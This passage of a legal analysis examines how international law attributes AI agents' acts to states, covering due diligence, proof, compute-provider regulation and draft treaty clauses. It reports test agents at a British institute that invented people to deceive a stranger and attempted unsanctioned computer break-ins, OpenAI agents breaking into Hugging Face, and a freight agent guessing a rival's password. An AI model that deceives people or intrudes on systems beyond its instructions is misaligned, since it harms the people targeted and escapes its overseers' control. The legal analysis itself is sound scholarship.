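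Gaeta has the better reading of the Articles, and her rule is harder to evade. If a government could disown whatever it hadn't been able to predict, it would have a reason to buy unpredictable systems. But she developed the argument for military cases in which an officer launches an attack and the weapon hits the wrong target. An AI agent can do a very different kind of thing from what its user started. The institute's staff started a test on simulated networks, and one of the agents invented people to deceive a stranger. Gaeta extends her reasoning to every intelligent system that state personnel deploy, which would make the deception Britain's act. A British lawyer could still argue that only the test was the institute's act.

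Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, answers that lawyer, but her answer would require a change in the law. For weapons in general, she agrees that the commander's decision to deploy is enough, without proof of fault or causation. But if a weapon passed its legal review and then malfunctioned in conditions like those of its tests, she finds it unfair for the state's responsibility to depend on the commander's wrongdoing. For future weapons that can rewrite their own rules of operation, she proposes treating the weapon as an agent of the state, equivalent to a state organ. In 1949 the ICJ defined an agent of an organization as, in short, any person through whom it acts, and Pacholska sees no reason the idea could not cover an object. Under her proposal, the weapon would have no rights, duties or legal personality.

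If this applied to the institute's tests, Britain would be responsible for its AI agents much as it is for a disobedient official. The deception would be a British act even if it had nothing to do with the assigned task. Pacholska calls for more research into how the rules on organs would apply to objects, and Article 7 would need the most thought. A human official can act in a private capacity, for example by robbing a bank, but it is hard to say what a private capacity would mean for software.

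### Four ways to connect a state to its agents

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article on designing AI agents that refuse to break a chosen treaty, compares four legal constructions for agents that states deploy. The last column of the table applies the British tests to each.

| Construction | What it would take | Would Britain answer for the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| A special liability regime for AI, like the one for space objects | A new treaty | Only if Britain had joined one that covered failed attempts |
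| International legal personality for the agent | A new treaty or a change in custom | Less clearly, because the agent might bear the duty instead |
| Domestic legal personality, with the agent as a state organ or a holder of public authority | A national law for each state's agents | Yes, even for unauthorized acts, but Britain has no such law |
| A tool without personality whose conduct is still the state's | A broad reading of the existing Articles | Probably |

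International legal personality is the capacity to hold rights or duties directly under international law. States have it in full, and international organizations have it to a lesser degree. Individuals have some rights and duties, and the Holy See can make treaties, but companies are not, in principle, international legal persons. As *Treaty-Following AI* points out, all the entities that have it ultimately consist of humans, so extending it to software would be a much bigger step than extending it to companies, and states have so far declined to do even that. It would also be counterproductive, because a treaty is supposed to commit the government, and an agent with duties of its own would stand between the victim and the government that deployed it.

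Giving the agent legal personality under domestic law would avoid this problem, since the state could designate it as one of its organs and would then answer for it under Article 7. But it would be strange for a government to do this voluntarily, because the main effect would be to increase its own responsibility.

*Treaty-Following AI* prefers to treat the agent as a tool. It reads the Commission's sentence about human beings as requiring that an act of the state involve "some" human action, not that humans perform all of it. Someone at the institute wrote the prompt and started the run, and that may be enough. This reading is plausible, but the Commission was writing in 2001 and almost certainly wasn't thinking about AI agents.

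The article then suggests three ways to attribute an agent's conduct to the state. The agent might count as a state organ because it depends completely on the state's computing power. It might be under the state's effective control because the state can switch it off. Or the state might adopt the agent's conduct as its own.

The argument from dependence works for a government that runs the model on its own computers, but if the government rents access to a model on a company's servers, the agent depends at least as much on the company. The argument from control is stronger in one respect than it would be for a human militia, because a government can switch off an agent but not a militia. But nobody was watching the institute's runs live, and the power to stop an agent is of little use to someone who doesn't know what it is doing. In *Nicaragua* the Court required control of the particular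 operation. Article 4 is therefore a safer basis for attributing the tests to Britain, treating the institute's staff as the state organ and the agent as their tool.

The institute did not adopt its agents' actions as its own. It acknowledged them but called them "unsanctioned" and, as Pinsent Masons reports, treated them as "a serious security incident." Iran did nearly the opposite in 1979, when it endorsed the seizure of the US embassy. If publishing its agents' mistakes counted as adopting them, a government would have little reason to be so open.

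Most of these positions make Britain answerable because it ran the tests itself, not because of what the agents did. OpenAI's agents actually broke into Hugging Face the same month, which was more serious, but OpenAI is a private company and the break-in was not an act of the United States. The attacks would also have been harder to attribute to Britain if it had paid a private firm to run identical tests. Testing might not count as exercising governmental authority under Article 5, and the firm's instructions would have covered only simulated targets, so they might not bring the attacks under Article 8 either. Only effective control over the runs would then connect the attacks to the British state.

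### Attribution without a breach

If the agents' conduct was Britain's, it was wrongful only if it breached an obligation, and it is hard to find one that it breached. International law forbids a state to intervene coercively in another state's affairs, but pressing a software maintainer to accept bad code doesn't coerce a government. International law also protects sovereignty, for example against physical harm by another state's AI agents, but the institute knows of no harm of any kind. Some governments, including France, hold that merely penetrating computers on their territory can violate their sovereignty. However, the agents' attempts failed, and Britain has maintained since 2018 that there is no separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations.

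A treaty with a behavior ban could change this result. If Britain had promised that no AI system it ran would enter a computer system, or try to, without the owner's permission, the failed attempts would have been a breach. That would be true even if the agents took their targets for part of the simulation, because a state can break such a promise without anyone intending to, unless the treaty makes intent a condition. The institute's technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, calls it "uncertain" how far the model recognized that the people were real.

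Some rules may excuse mistakes. Pacholska imagines an automated system guarding a military base that identifies a group approaching at night as a threat. They are villagers who have fled an attack and are carrying machetes to protect themselves. Human sentries confirm the threat, and the commander orders the system to fire. The attack is the state's act, but Pacholska argues it doesn't breach the rule against attacking civilians if the mistake was honest and reasonable. Gaeta thinks such mistakes make no difference to whether an attack breaches many of the rules on attacks, including this one. The disagreement isn't about AI or attribution, but it would also arise under any behavior ban whose text didn't address mistakes.

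Britain would almost certainly fail if it pleaded force majeure for the incident, because the institute had decided that open internet access was an acceptable risk. Under the Articles, force majeure excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to comply, but not if the state helped to bring the situation about or assumed the risk of it.

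A state that commits a wrong has to stop it, offer assurances against repetition where the circumstances require them, and repair any injury. AISI reports that it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and it has since tightened its rules on internet access. Britain has therefore already done much of what a breach would have required, without any other state having shown that there was one. (Whether it took enough care is a separate question, which arises even for conduct that isn't the state's.)

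### Proving whose agent it was

Britain's case is unusual because the institute published the evidence itself. Normally a state that suffers an attack has to find out that an AI agent was involved, whose agent it was and which government, if any, was behind it. Chen and colleagues warn that AI can hide the human decisions that state responsibility has traditionally depended on. Whoever ran the agent usually holds the logs that would reveal those decisions.

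Two Chinese and two European scholars wrote the report, and they agree on much of the law. They accept the Articles' rules on attribution as customary law, and they agree that the state where an attack originated doesn't currently have to prove its innocence, even though it usually has easier access to the evidence. In court, the party that alleges a fact has to prove it, and the ICJ requires "fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest accusations. AI tools may help investigators sort through large amounts of data, but using them doesn't lower the standard of proof.

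The two teams disagree mainly about disputes that never reach a court. The Chinese team would put the burden of proof on the victim state in these disputes too. The European team expects an accuser to support its claims but thinks the formal burden applies only in courts and tribunals. The Chinese team also wants a minimum standard of evidence before a state takes countermeasures, which are steps to make a wrongdoer comply that would otherwise be unlawful. The European team thinks the law sets no such standard, though a state that retaliates against the wrong country may itself break the law.

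Suppose an intelligence service hacks into a foreign defense ministry and copies the records of a training run that a capability ban forbids. The Chinese team argues that evidence a state obtained illegally should not, in principle, support a public accusation, and that countermeasures based on it would be unlawful. The European team would let the state rely on the records if they were accurate, but would hold it responsible for the hacking. A government that suspected a secret project would often have no other evidence, so the Chinese position would protect the suspected state where inspections had failed. But the European position gives every government an excuse to break into its rivals' laboratories.

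They also place different emphasis on disclosure. No government that has published a position on international law in cyberspace claims that the law requires a state to disclose the evidence behind a public accusation. The Chinese team warns that secret evidence makes false accusations and unjustified retaliation more likely. The scholars speak for themselves, not for their governments. But it would be easy to accuse the United States or China of secretly training a banned model, and the accusation would be hard to check.

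## The state's duty to prevent breaches by private parties

A government that had no part in a company's banned training run may still be responsible for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The run itself is not treated as the state's act. Serbia lost part of the *Bosnian Genocide* case on this ground because its government had influence over the Bosnian Serb army and did nothing to prevent the Srebrenica massacre.

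For AI, the duty to prevent breaches will probably matter more than attribution, since private companies train most of the strongest models. An accuser doesn't have to prove that officials ordered or controlled anything. But if the state tried hard enough to prevent the breach, it has done no wrong, even if the company broke the ban. It would not have this defense if the act were its own.

### From mines to greenhouse gases

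In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines. In 1949 the ICJ still held Albania responsible, because it must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016) reproduces the principle the Court relied on, that every state is obliged "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for anything "contrary to the rights of other States". *Corfu Channel Case*, a commentary on the judgment, adds that Albania was at fault for not trying afterward to find and punish the people who laid the mines.

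In the next case, Uruguay had authorized private companies to build two pulp mills on the river that forms its border with Argentina, and Argentina complained about the lack of consultation and the pollution. In 2010 the ICJ said that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules and to show "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", which includes monitoring private operators. According to the ICJ's press release on the judgment, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), Uruguay had breached its duty to cooperate with Argentina while it was planning the mills, but not its duty to protect the river.

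A year later, in its opinion on seabed mining, ITLOS described the sponsoring state's duty as one "to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost". The judges thought it unreasonable to make a state liable for every violation by a company under its jurisdiction, but unsatisfactory to excuse the state merely because the company's conduct wasn't its own. They called due diligence a "variable concept", since measures that were once good enough may become inadequate as scientific knowledge advances, and the standard "has to be more severe for the riskier activities".

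In July 2025 the ICJ applied the same reasoning to climate change in an advisory opinion. Some governments had argued that they could not be responsible for greenhouse gases emitted by private companies. The Court replied that a state can be responsible for its own "failure to exercise regulatory due diligence", for example by not passing laws to limit private emissions, even if the companies' conduct is not attributed to it. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but courts and governments take them seriously. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, reads the opinion as requiring states to "do their utmost" to mitigate climate change, which is close to the wording ITLOS had used for mining.

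### Checking whether a government did enough

"Utmost" is hard to apply to a ministry's files. The cases suggest five more specific things to check.

| Part of the duty | What the courts have looked for | Evidence in an AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether the state knew of the danger or had plausible signs of it | Incident reports, test results, warnings from other governments |
| Capacity | The state's money, expertise and power over the activity | Staff who can test a model, and legal power to enter a laboratory |
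| Laws | Legislation, administrative procedures and a way to enforce them | A licensing act with penalties |
| Enforcement | Monitoring of private operators | Inspections carried out, orders issued, cases brought |
| Danger | Stricter measures where harm is more likely or more serious | More scrutiny for the most capable models |

The ICJ's climate opinion requires states to "actively pursue the scientific information" they need to judge a risk, so a ministry that never asked laboratories for their test results could not use its ignorance as a defence. The court accepted that a state without the resources to obtain or act on the science may not be in breach if it fails to prevent harm, but it expects more from a state as its economy develops.

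Due diligence also requires a state to assess the risk before an activity that could seriously harm a neighbor's environment, and it may require the state to notify and consult the neighbor. As in Uruguay's case, these duties can decide the outcome even when nobody proves pollution. If the same approach applied to AI, a government would have to assess a dangerous training run before it started and warn other countries about risks that crossed their borders.

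Judges would assess the state's conduct by what was reasonable at the time, so a regulator that made a defensible decision would not be negligent just because an unexpected attack occurred later.

### Capability bans: a few laboratories that everyone can name

A treaty might require each member to prevent anyone in its territory from training a model that can break into secured computers by itself. The standard of due diligence would be high for a state where the leading AI companies operate, because its government knows which companies might train such a model. They are few, they announce their products, and they need huge data centers. The United States and China also have the money and the engineers to supervise them. Inspectors can visit half a dozen laboratories, which makes this kind of ban easier to enforce than a ban on making drugs at home.

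Passing a law would therefore not be enough without licensing and inspections to enforce it. The voluntary scheme that the United States set up in June 2026 would probably fall short, because companies may refuse requests made under it, and ITLOS expected a state to use its own legal system to secure compliance.

A host state could meet this standard even if a laboratory broke the ban. If a company hid a second set of test results from competent inspectors, the company would be at fault but the government might not be. The standard also suits the poor state of AI testing. Nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability, but a government can show that it used the best tests available and left a margin for error.

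Without a treaty, it is uncertain whether the host state would be in breach before the model hurt anyone. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, the ICJ held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. But under the climate opinion, states have a duty as soon as there is a risk of significant harm, and they can breach their procedural duties without any damage occurring. A government that ignored a laboratory with a dangerous model on a locked server would cite *Bosnian Genocide* in its defence against accusers relying on the climate opinion. A treaty that bans training such a model avoids this dispute, because the ban has been broken once the model exists.

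The duty would be much lighter for a state with no frontier laboratory, at least until a developer moved in.

### Use bans: millions of people with a chatbot

A ban on using AI to commit fraud or break into computers applies to everyone who has access to a model. No government can read all their conversations, and one that tried would violate their privacy. A single case of fraud committed with a chatbot is therefore almost no evidence about whether the state has been diligent.

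A reasonable effort would mean making the use a crime, training police to investigate it, answering requests from foreign police and requiring deployers to act on reports of misuse. The case against a state becomes much stronger once the state knows about a particular offender. Suppose foreign police send a government the address of a building where criminals use AI agents to empty bank accounts abroad. The police write again every month for a year, but nobody visits the building. The government knew where the criminals were and could have sent officers, so its position resembles Albania's in the Corfu Channel case.

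The ICJ pointed out that acts which seem insignificant in isolation may together cause significant harm, and that states must assess their combined effect. The court was discussing emissions, but a government that dismissed 100,000 small frauds one by one would make a similar mistake.

The duty is spread over several states as well as many users. The fraudster's state can use its police, the deployer's state can make the deployer close the account, and the developer's host state can require better safeguards. A court would judge each state by what it could do, so one state's failure would not excuse the others. If the user is a police force or an army, this analysis is unnecessary because the rules on attribution already make the use the state's own act.

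### Behavior bans: what a government could have foreseen

The freight agent that guessed a rival's password shows the difficulty with behavior bans. No official had heard of the booking service. If the rival exporter were in another country, that country's government would have to argue that the software firm's government should have foreseen something like this.

Just Security identifies a possible gap in accountability because AI agents may act unpredictably. The gap is narrower if a government has to foresee only the general kind of harm, as in negligence law. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, makes a related argument that when states carry out their own cyber operations, harm from known weaknesses in AI systems is foreseeable. These weaknesses include vulnerability to data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a system learns from. In Marques's view, only highly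 sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the link between the state's conduct and the harm. The argument also applies to AI agents run by private parties, although the state's conduct in that case is how it regulates the agents, not the operation itself.

Since the disclosures of July 2026, no government can plausibly treat break-ins by unsupervised agents as a problem confined to laboratories. However, a government doesn't automatically know what its companies know. Without a reporting rule, it would have learned of OpenAI's earlier warning signs only from the company's public announcements. It should have known earlier if a careful government in its position would already have required such reports, and one that hosts frontier developers probably would have.

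A duty to take reasonable steps can't require a method that nobody has, so a state would not be in breach merely because an agent exceeded its instructions. The state could be in breach if it let companies run agents on hospital or power networks without any approval step, since restricting access is possible today. If a behavior is dangerous enough, forbidding the deployment may be the only adequate measure.

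### Whether the duty exists beyond the environment and online

All this assumes that international law imposes a duty to prevent AI harm. Just Security says only that the law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow AI agents to be developed and deployed in their territory. In its account, this duty would cover harm to companies and individuals abroad as well as to other governments, whether an agent malfunctions or someone misuses it.

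The Corfu Channel principle is broad enough to support such a duty, since it refers to "every State" and isn't limited to mines or the sea. But most of the later law comes from narrower sources. The sponsors' duty in seabed mining comes from a treaty, Serbia's came from the Genocide Convention, and the duty in the Pulp Mills and climate cases concerns the environment. A skeptic can reply that due diligence is a standard for measuring compliance with particular obligations and creates none by itself. The question is open enough that the International Law Commission's 2024 report included a paper by Penelope Ridings on due diligence across international law.

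The Corfu Channel principle covers only acts that a state knowingly allows and that violate another state's rights. Hacking a private exporter might not violate any right of the exporter's government, since states disagree about whether hacking into computers on a country's territory infringes its sovereignty.

Governments disagree about whether they have a legal duty to prevent harm done online from their territory. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states "should not knowingly allow their territory" to be used for wrongful acts committed by computer, but listed this as a voluntary norm. Britain argued in 2021 that the choice of a non-binding norm showed there was not yet enough state practice to establish a binding rule of due diligence for cyberspace. The Netherlands has treated due diligence online as a legal obligation since 2019. The Dutch view seems better in principle,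 because a rule about territory should not depend on whether the danger is in a harbor or on a server. But customary law depends on what states accept, and a government defending itself in an AI case would cite Britain's position.

The dispute matters less when the harm is physical. If a model helps somebody release a pathogen that spreads across a border, lawyers can rely on older rules about dangerous activities. They have much less to rely on when the harm is not physical, such as when an agent copies freight rates.

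### The argument that states must already regulate catastrophic AI risk

Druzin and colleagues go further than most in claiming that states are already obliged to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. Their argument, published in March 2025, has two legal bases.

The first is the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The principle began in environmental law, but versions of it appear in treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and in a trade agreement on food safety. Druzin and colleagues conclude that it is now general enough to cover AI. They add that ITLOS treated precaution as part of due diligence, so a state breaches its duty if it disregards plausible signs of danger.

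The second basis is the right to life, which obliges governments to protect people as well as not to kill them. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, expects states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" even if nobody has died. The European Court of Human Rights has required governments to regulate dangerous activities such as waste sites and reservoirs, with rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision. The Court has also applied the duty to natural disasters, so the threat doesn't have to come from a person. Druzin and colleagues would apply the duty to private laboratories and to an AI system that had escaped human control.

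Critics object that AI's benefits are certain while the danger of extinction is speculative, so governments should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that proof may come too late to be useful. They also point out that Cass Sunstein, whose criticism of the precautionary principle these critics often cite, accepts a large margin of safety for catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate.

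That is a good reason to regulate, but it doesn't show that the law already requires regulation. The argument's own footnotes contain much of the contrary evidence. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body found that the precautionary principle still awaited "authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law, and a 2007 article by Arie Trouwborst limits the principle's reach in general international law to the environment. The ICJ's climate opinion, delivered four months after the argument appeared, only partly supports it. The Court agreed with ITLOS that a state may not disregard plausible risks, but it was discussing the environment, and it listed precaution among the "guiding principles" for interpreting other rules. On that view, precaution can make an existing duty stricter but can't create a new one.

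The climate case also rested on much firmer science. The Court called the standard of care "stringent" partly because the risk to the climate is "indisputably established". For AI, Druzin and colleagues rely partly on a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. That plausibly indicates danger, but it is far from a scientific consensus. The evidence that AI agents will break into computers is now far better than the evidence that they will cause human extinction, so the duty is easier to defend for cyberattacks than for extinction.

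The human rights cases are similarly limited, because they mostly concern an identified hazard near identified people. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, for example, a methane explosion at a rubbish dump killed 39 people two years after an expert report had warned of the danger. Druzin and colleagues also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Human Rights Committee considered a threat from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away. The Committee found violations of other rights but not of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act.

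Another difficulty is that the victims might live anywhere. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has accepted that a state can owe duties to people abroad who are harmed by activities in its territory. The European Court of Human Rights was much more cautious in 2024, when it refused to let six young people in Portugal bring a climate claim against other European governments. China, which hosts many of the strongest AI laboratories outside the United States, has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Druzin and colleagues answer that the right to life binds every state as customary law. That is true of the right's core but less certain for a duty to prevent speculative harm to foreigners.

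The argument still supports a more modest duty. A state that hosts frontier developers can't ignore serious warnings, and it probably has to assess the danger and have some means of acting on it. The argument doesn't establish a capability ban, and Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to others. A government could license and supervise its laboratories, let them continue their work, and still claim to have complied.

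### Proving harm and causation

A state that alleges a breach also has to prove it, and Argentina could not prove the pollution it alleged. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the judges examined both sides' evidence in detail before they rejected the claim. They also found that a precautionary approach did not shift the burden of proof to Uruguay. By analogy, a government that suspected a foreign laboratory of training a banned model would have to produce evidence, even though the laboratory and its host state held nearly all of it.

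In the Corfu Channel case, the Court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania's control over its waters made direct evidence hard to obtain. That control did not reverse the burden of proof. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, so anyone laying a minefield there could hardly have gone unnoticed. The Soviet judge, Sergei Krylov, dissented, objecting that a court should not condemn a state on probabilities. In an AI case, chip purchases and a sudden rise in a data center's electricity use might support a similar inference that the government knew about a large training run, but they would not show what the model could do.

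Causation matters only for some remedies. Even without proving damage, an injured state could demand that a negligent host state start supervising its laboratories. According to the climate opinion, compensation requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the failure and the loss, which a court can't presume.

The ICJ awarded no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the massacre, because nobody had shown that Serbia could have averted it by trying.

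An AI claim could easily fail at the same point. In the earlier example, where a model trained in one country helps a customer in another to grow a pathogen, the victims' government would have to show that the model's help made a difference and that proper supervision would have prevented it. If four other companies' models would have given the same answer, the host state could argue that its negligence changed nothing. The ICJ has held that several causes acting together do not necessarily free a state from paying, and that an injured state may pursue each responsible state separately. But a court would still have to decide how much of the loss to attribute to a regulator that failed to inspect an AI laboratory whose customer committed a crime.

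There may also be no court to decide a dispute over this duty, because the ICJ can hear one only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. In its advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ described the main obligations as owed to all states, so even an uninjured state may complain of a breach. No court has extended this to AI. The General Assembly could request an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change, without the consent of the states that host the laboratories.

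### Using cloud and compute providers

Many developers and deployers rent their chips from cloud companies, which know who is paying and can shut the machines off. *From Compute to Coercion*, a paper on AI-enabled operations that fall short of the use of force, proposes that states carry out their due diligence partly by regulating these providers. The providers would owe no general duty of due diligence under international law, but they would have to follow the domestic rules that the state sets to meet its own duty.

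A provider would first verify who the customer is and who controls it. It would record how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and report defined high-risk activity to the regulator. It would suspend the customer if the regulator ordered it to, or in emergencies defined by law. The paper proposes heavier duties where the possible harm is more serious or more likely, where the provider knows more about the risk, and where it has more control over the infrastructure or more leverage over the customer.

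Requiring compute providers to report large orders would work best for capability bans. If 16 H100 chips can perform 10^22 operations in about a week, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy 16,000 of them for ten weeks. No provider could overlook such an order. A regulator that received every provider's reports could also add up the parts of a run that a developer had split among several providers. But a week's work on 16 chips looks like any other small job, so reporting would probably miss someone fine-tuning a downloaded model to do one dangerous thing.

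The provider can tell from its records how much computing a customer uses more easily than what the computing is for. It can see that a customer is training a large model, but not whether the model will be able to design a pathogen. Under a use ban, the provider may have to wait for a complaint, because searching every customer's data would expose trade secrets and private conversations. The provider could be more useful under a behavior ban. If an agent running on rented machines started attacking outsiders and its operator could not be reached, the provider might be the only company able to stop it quickly.

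Some of the largest developers own their data centers, and a company can't be expected to report itself as reliably as it would report a customer. The state would have to inspect those centers directly. A developer could also rent machines in a country with no reporting rules, and its home government would then depend on the developer's disclosures or the other state's help.

These records would also help a government defend itself if another state accused it of tolerating a banned training run. It could produce the reports it had received, the questions its officials had asked and the suspensions they had ordered. But the records would be evidence against a government that had received a report of a 16,000-chip run by an unlicensed company and left it unread.

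## Writing the division of duties into an agreement

A government accused of tolerating a banned training run may have to argue for years about how much care it was required to take. Negotiators can avoid much of this by specifying in the treaty who must comply, who pays and which state is responsible. Older treaties on weapons, spacecraft, nuclear reactors and war crimes divide these duties in different ways, and an AI treaty could borrow from any of them.

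### Making private breaches a crime

The Chemical Weapons Convention reaches private parties through its members' own laws. Its Article VII, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each member to back the ban with criminal penalties and to extend them to its own citizens abroad. An AI version could read:

> Each party shall, within twelve months of joining, make it a crime for any person or company in its territory to do what this treaty forbids. The law shall also cover the party's citizens and companies abroad.

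The deadline and the mention of companies abroad are both new. Article VII sets no deadline and extends the law abroad only for "natural persons". A developer could still avoid the clause by setting up a subsidiary under another country's law, so a careful drafter would also cover companies that the party's own companies control.

The main weakness is that governments are slow to pass the laws. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, publishes a yearly count based on what governments report about themselves. Its *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) found that, 28 years after the convention took effect, 130 of the 193 members had laws covering all the basic measures. Another 36 had laws covering some of them, and 27 had no law or had not reported one.

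Technical updates take even longer to reach national law. In 2019 the members changed the convention's strictest list of chemicals, and the change bound all of them from June 2020. Five years later, the OPCW could confirm the change in the national law of only 82. Some countries copy the list into a statute and have to amend it after each change, while others refer directly to the convention's list. An AI treaty would probably have to revise its tests and thresholds far more often than the convention's list is revised. It should therefore ask members to refer to the current version in their laws, although some constitutions may not let a criminal law change automatically.

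The Biological Weapons Convention has a shorter clause. Article IV requires each member to take any measures necessary to "prohibit and prevent" the development and possession of these weapons, as quoted in *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The article does not mention criminal penalties, so members have more freedom to choose their methods. But the word "prevent" would be useful in an AI agreement, because outlawing a kind of training does little to prevent it without inspections.

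Both conventions bind only their members. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* binds every state. It forbids states to support private groups that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires them to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" against such groups. Chatham House explains that the Council could impose these duties because it had declared the spread of these weapons a threat to peace, which allowed it to make binding rules under Chapter VII of the UN Charter.

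A similar resolution on AI would bind a state that had refused to join the treaty. However, the United States and China, the two main host states, can each veto a resolution, so the Council might act against a small state that took in a fleeing developer but not against either of them.

Criminalization works best for bans on private use, since only national police can deal with millions of users. A capability ban also needs the word "prevent" and a licensing system, because prosecution starts after the dangerous model exists.

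### Making a state answer for its companies

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a private launch can make a government responsible even if no official ordered or controlled it. Article VI, in UNOOSA's *International Space Law* (2025), a collection from the UN's space office, makes states responsible for "national activities in outer space", including those of "non-governmental entities". It also requires the appropriate state to authorize private activities and supervise them continuously. A version for AI could read:

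> Each party is responsible for every AI training run in its territory as if it had carried out the run itself. No one shall begin a run above the agreed size without the party's authorization.

Under this clause, a host state would be in breach even if it had taken reasonable steps and the laboratory had deceived its inspectors.

The wording of Article VI is less clear than this. Jack Wright Nelson, a space lawyer, describes two readings in Völkerrechtsblog's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (2025). Under the traditional reading, "national activities" means everything a country's nationals do in space. Under the second, it means only conduct that the general rules already attribute to the state, so a government just has to authorize and supervise private companies. The second reading might free purely private missions from having to conform to the treaty, although commercial providers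 now account for 70 percent of launches.

Nelson expects the two readings to produce similar results. A state can't lawfully authorize what the treaty forbids it to do, and if it misses a violation, others can accuse it of poor supervision. The results would differ more for AI because a careful regulator can miss an ability that a model never displayed, while inspectors can hardly overlook a weapons test on the Moon unless they are careless. The AI clause therefore avoids the phrase "national activities".

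Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a spacecraft, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or facility is "absolutely liable" for damage the spacecraft causes on the ground. If several states are liable, the injured state can claim the whole sum from any of them. When two spacecraft collide and the debris causes damage in a third state, the two launching states split the compensation according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish who was at fault.

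In January 1978 a Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, broke up over Canada. Canada made a formal claim the following year, and the Soviet Union agreed in April 1981 to pay C$3 million, according to UNOOSA's *Bilateral and Multilateral Agreements Governing Space Activities*. That was just under half of what Canada had asked for. *After the Fall*, an analysis of the Canadian claims, notes that the settlement "did not expressly acknowledge legal liability" and that the case was never litigated. The case also involved a government's own satellite, so it is weak evidence that a government would pay a claim over a private company's satellite.

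The space treaties are a good model for a capability ban, because a government can authorize large training runs one by one, much as it licenses launches. They are a poor model for a ban on private use, because no government would agree to answer for everything its residents type into a chatbot. The Liability Convention's definition of damage would also need rewriting, since it covers death, injury and harm to property but might not include a stolen file.

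### Making one operator pay

Under the 1963 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage, the operator of a reactor is liable for an accident regardless of fault, and victims generally can't sue anyone else, including the manufacturer of a faulty valve. Lawyers call this "channeling". The operator must carry insurance, and the state where the reactor is located may cap the operator's liability. If the insurance falls short, that state must pay the difference up to the cap. The original convention allowed a cap as low as $5 million per accident, and a 1997 protocol raised the minimum to 300 million special drawing rights, a unit based on several major currencies.

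A clause for AI agents could make the deployer the operator:

> If an AI agent commits an act that this treaty forbids it to commit, its deployer shall compensate anyone harmed, regardless of who was at fault. The deployer shall carry insurance for this purpose, and may recover a share of the compensation from the developer if the model was defective.

The second sentence differs from the nuclear model, where the operator can normally recover from a supplier only if their contract allows it. A deployer can't inspect how a developer trained a model the way a reactor operator can inspect a valve before installing it. If the developer were immune, it would also have less reason to make its models safer.

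Channeling liability to the deployer suits behavior bans because the victim of a break-in by an AI agent rarely knows whether poor training or poor supervision caused it. The victim can claim from the deployer, and the companies can argue about fault later. Channeling does much less for a capability ban, because a model on a locked server can have the banned capability without having harmed anyone who could claim.

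The clause fails if nobody can identify the deployer or if the deployer's country has not joined the treaty. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, the Soviet Union belonged to neither of the nuclear liability conventions then in force, so foreign farmers with contaminated land had no claim under them.

### Putting individuals on trial

Fines do little to deter a government, and its own prosecutors may not charge its officials. The Rome Statute addresses this by allowing an international court to try individuals when national courts are unwilling or unable to do so. Holding office does not protect them. A military commander can also be guilty of crimes committed by troops under their control if the commander should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to stop them.

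States could add a crime for the gravest uses of AI:

> Any person who orders an AI system to decide on the launch of a nuclear weapon, or knowingly permits it to do so, commits an international crime, whatever office that person holds.

This option suits use bans on governments, where an identifiable official chooses the forbidden purpose. It is a poor fit for behavior bans because the rule on commanders assumes that a subordinate committed a crime, and a court would probably not treat software as a subordinate with criminal intent. A capability ban has a similar problem if a model gains an ability that its developer did not expect. Another obstacle is that the United States, China and Russia do not belong to the court.

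### Naming the agents that a state answers for

States can settle in one treaty clause whether the unplanned acts of a government's AI agent count as acts of the state. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states expressly include their agents in a treaty's terms, by listing either whole model families or particular running copies. Otherwise, a sophisticated agent built to follow the treaty might conclude that the text binds only states and leaves the agent free to act.

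A version for ordinary government agents could read:

> Each party shall register every AI agent that its public bodies run or instruct. The acts of such an agent, and of any copy it makes, are acts of the party, whether or not anyone instructed them and whether or not the party registered the agent.

Under the closing words, a government can't avoid responsibility by leaving an agent off the register. The word "instruct" covers a ministry that hires an agent from a private firm instead of running its own. Had this clause been in force, Britain would have been responsible for what its institute's agents did in July 2026, if those acts breached an obligation.

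The clause is narrow because registers don't scale well. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, points out that a general register could cover every computer program. Helsinki and Amsterdam started registers in 2020, but only for systems the cities themselves use. For private systems, Chesterman proposes a different red line, with states preventing the deployment of any AI system that can't be traced to an owner, operator or manufacturer. A digital signature in the system's code could make it traceable without a central list.

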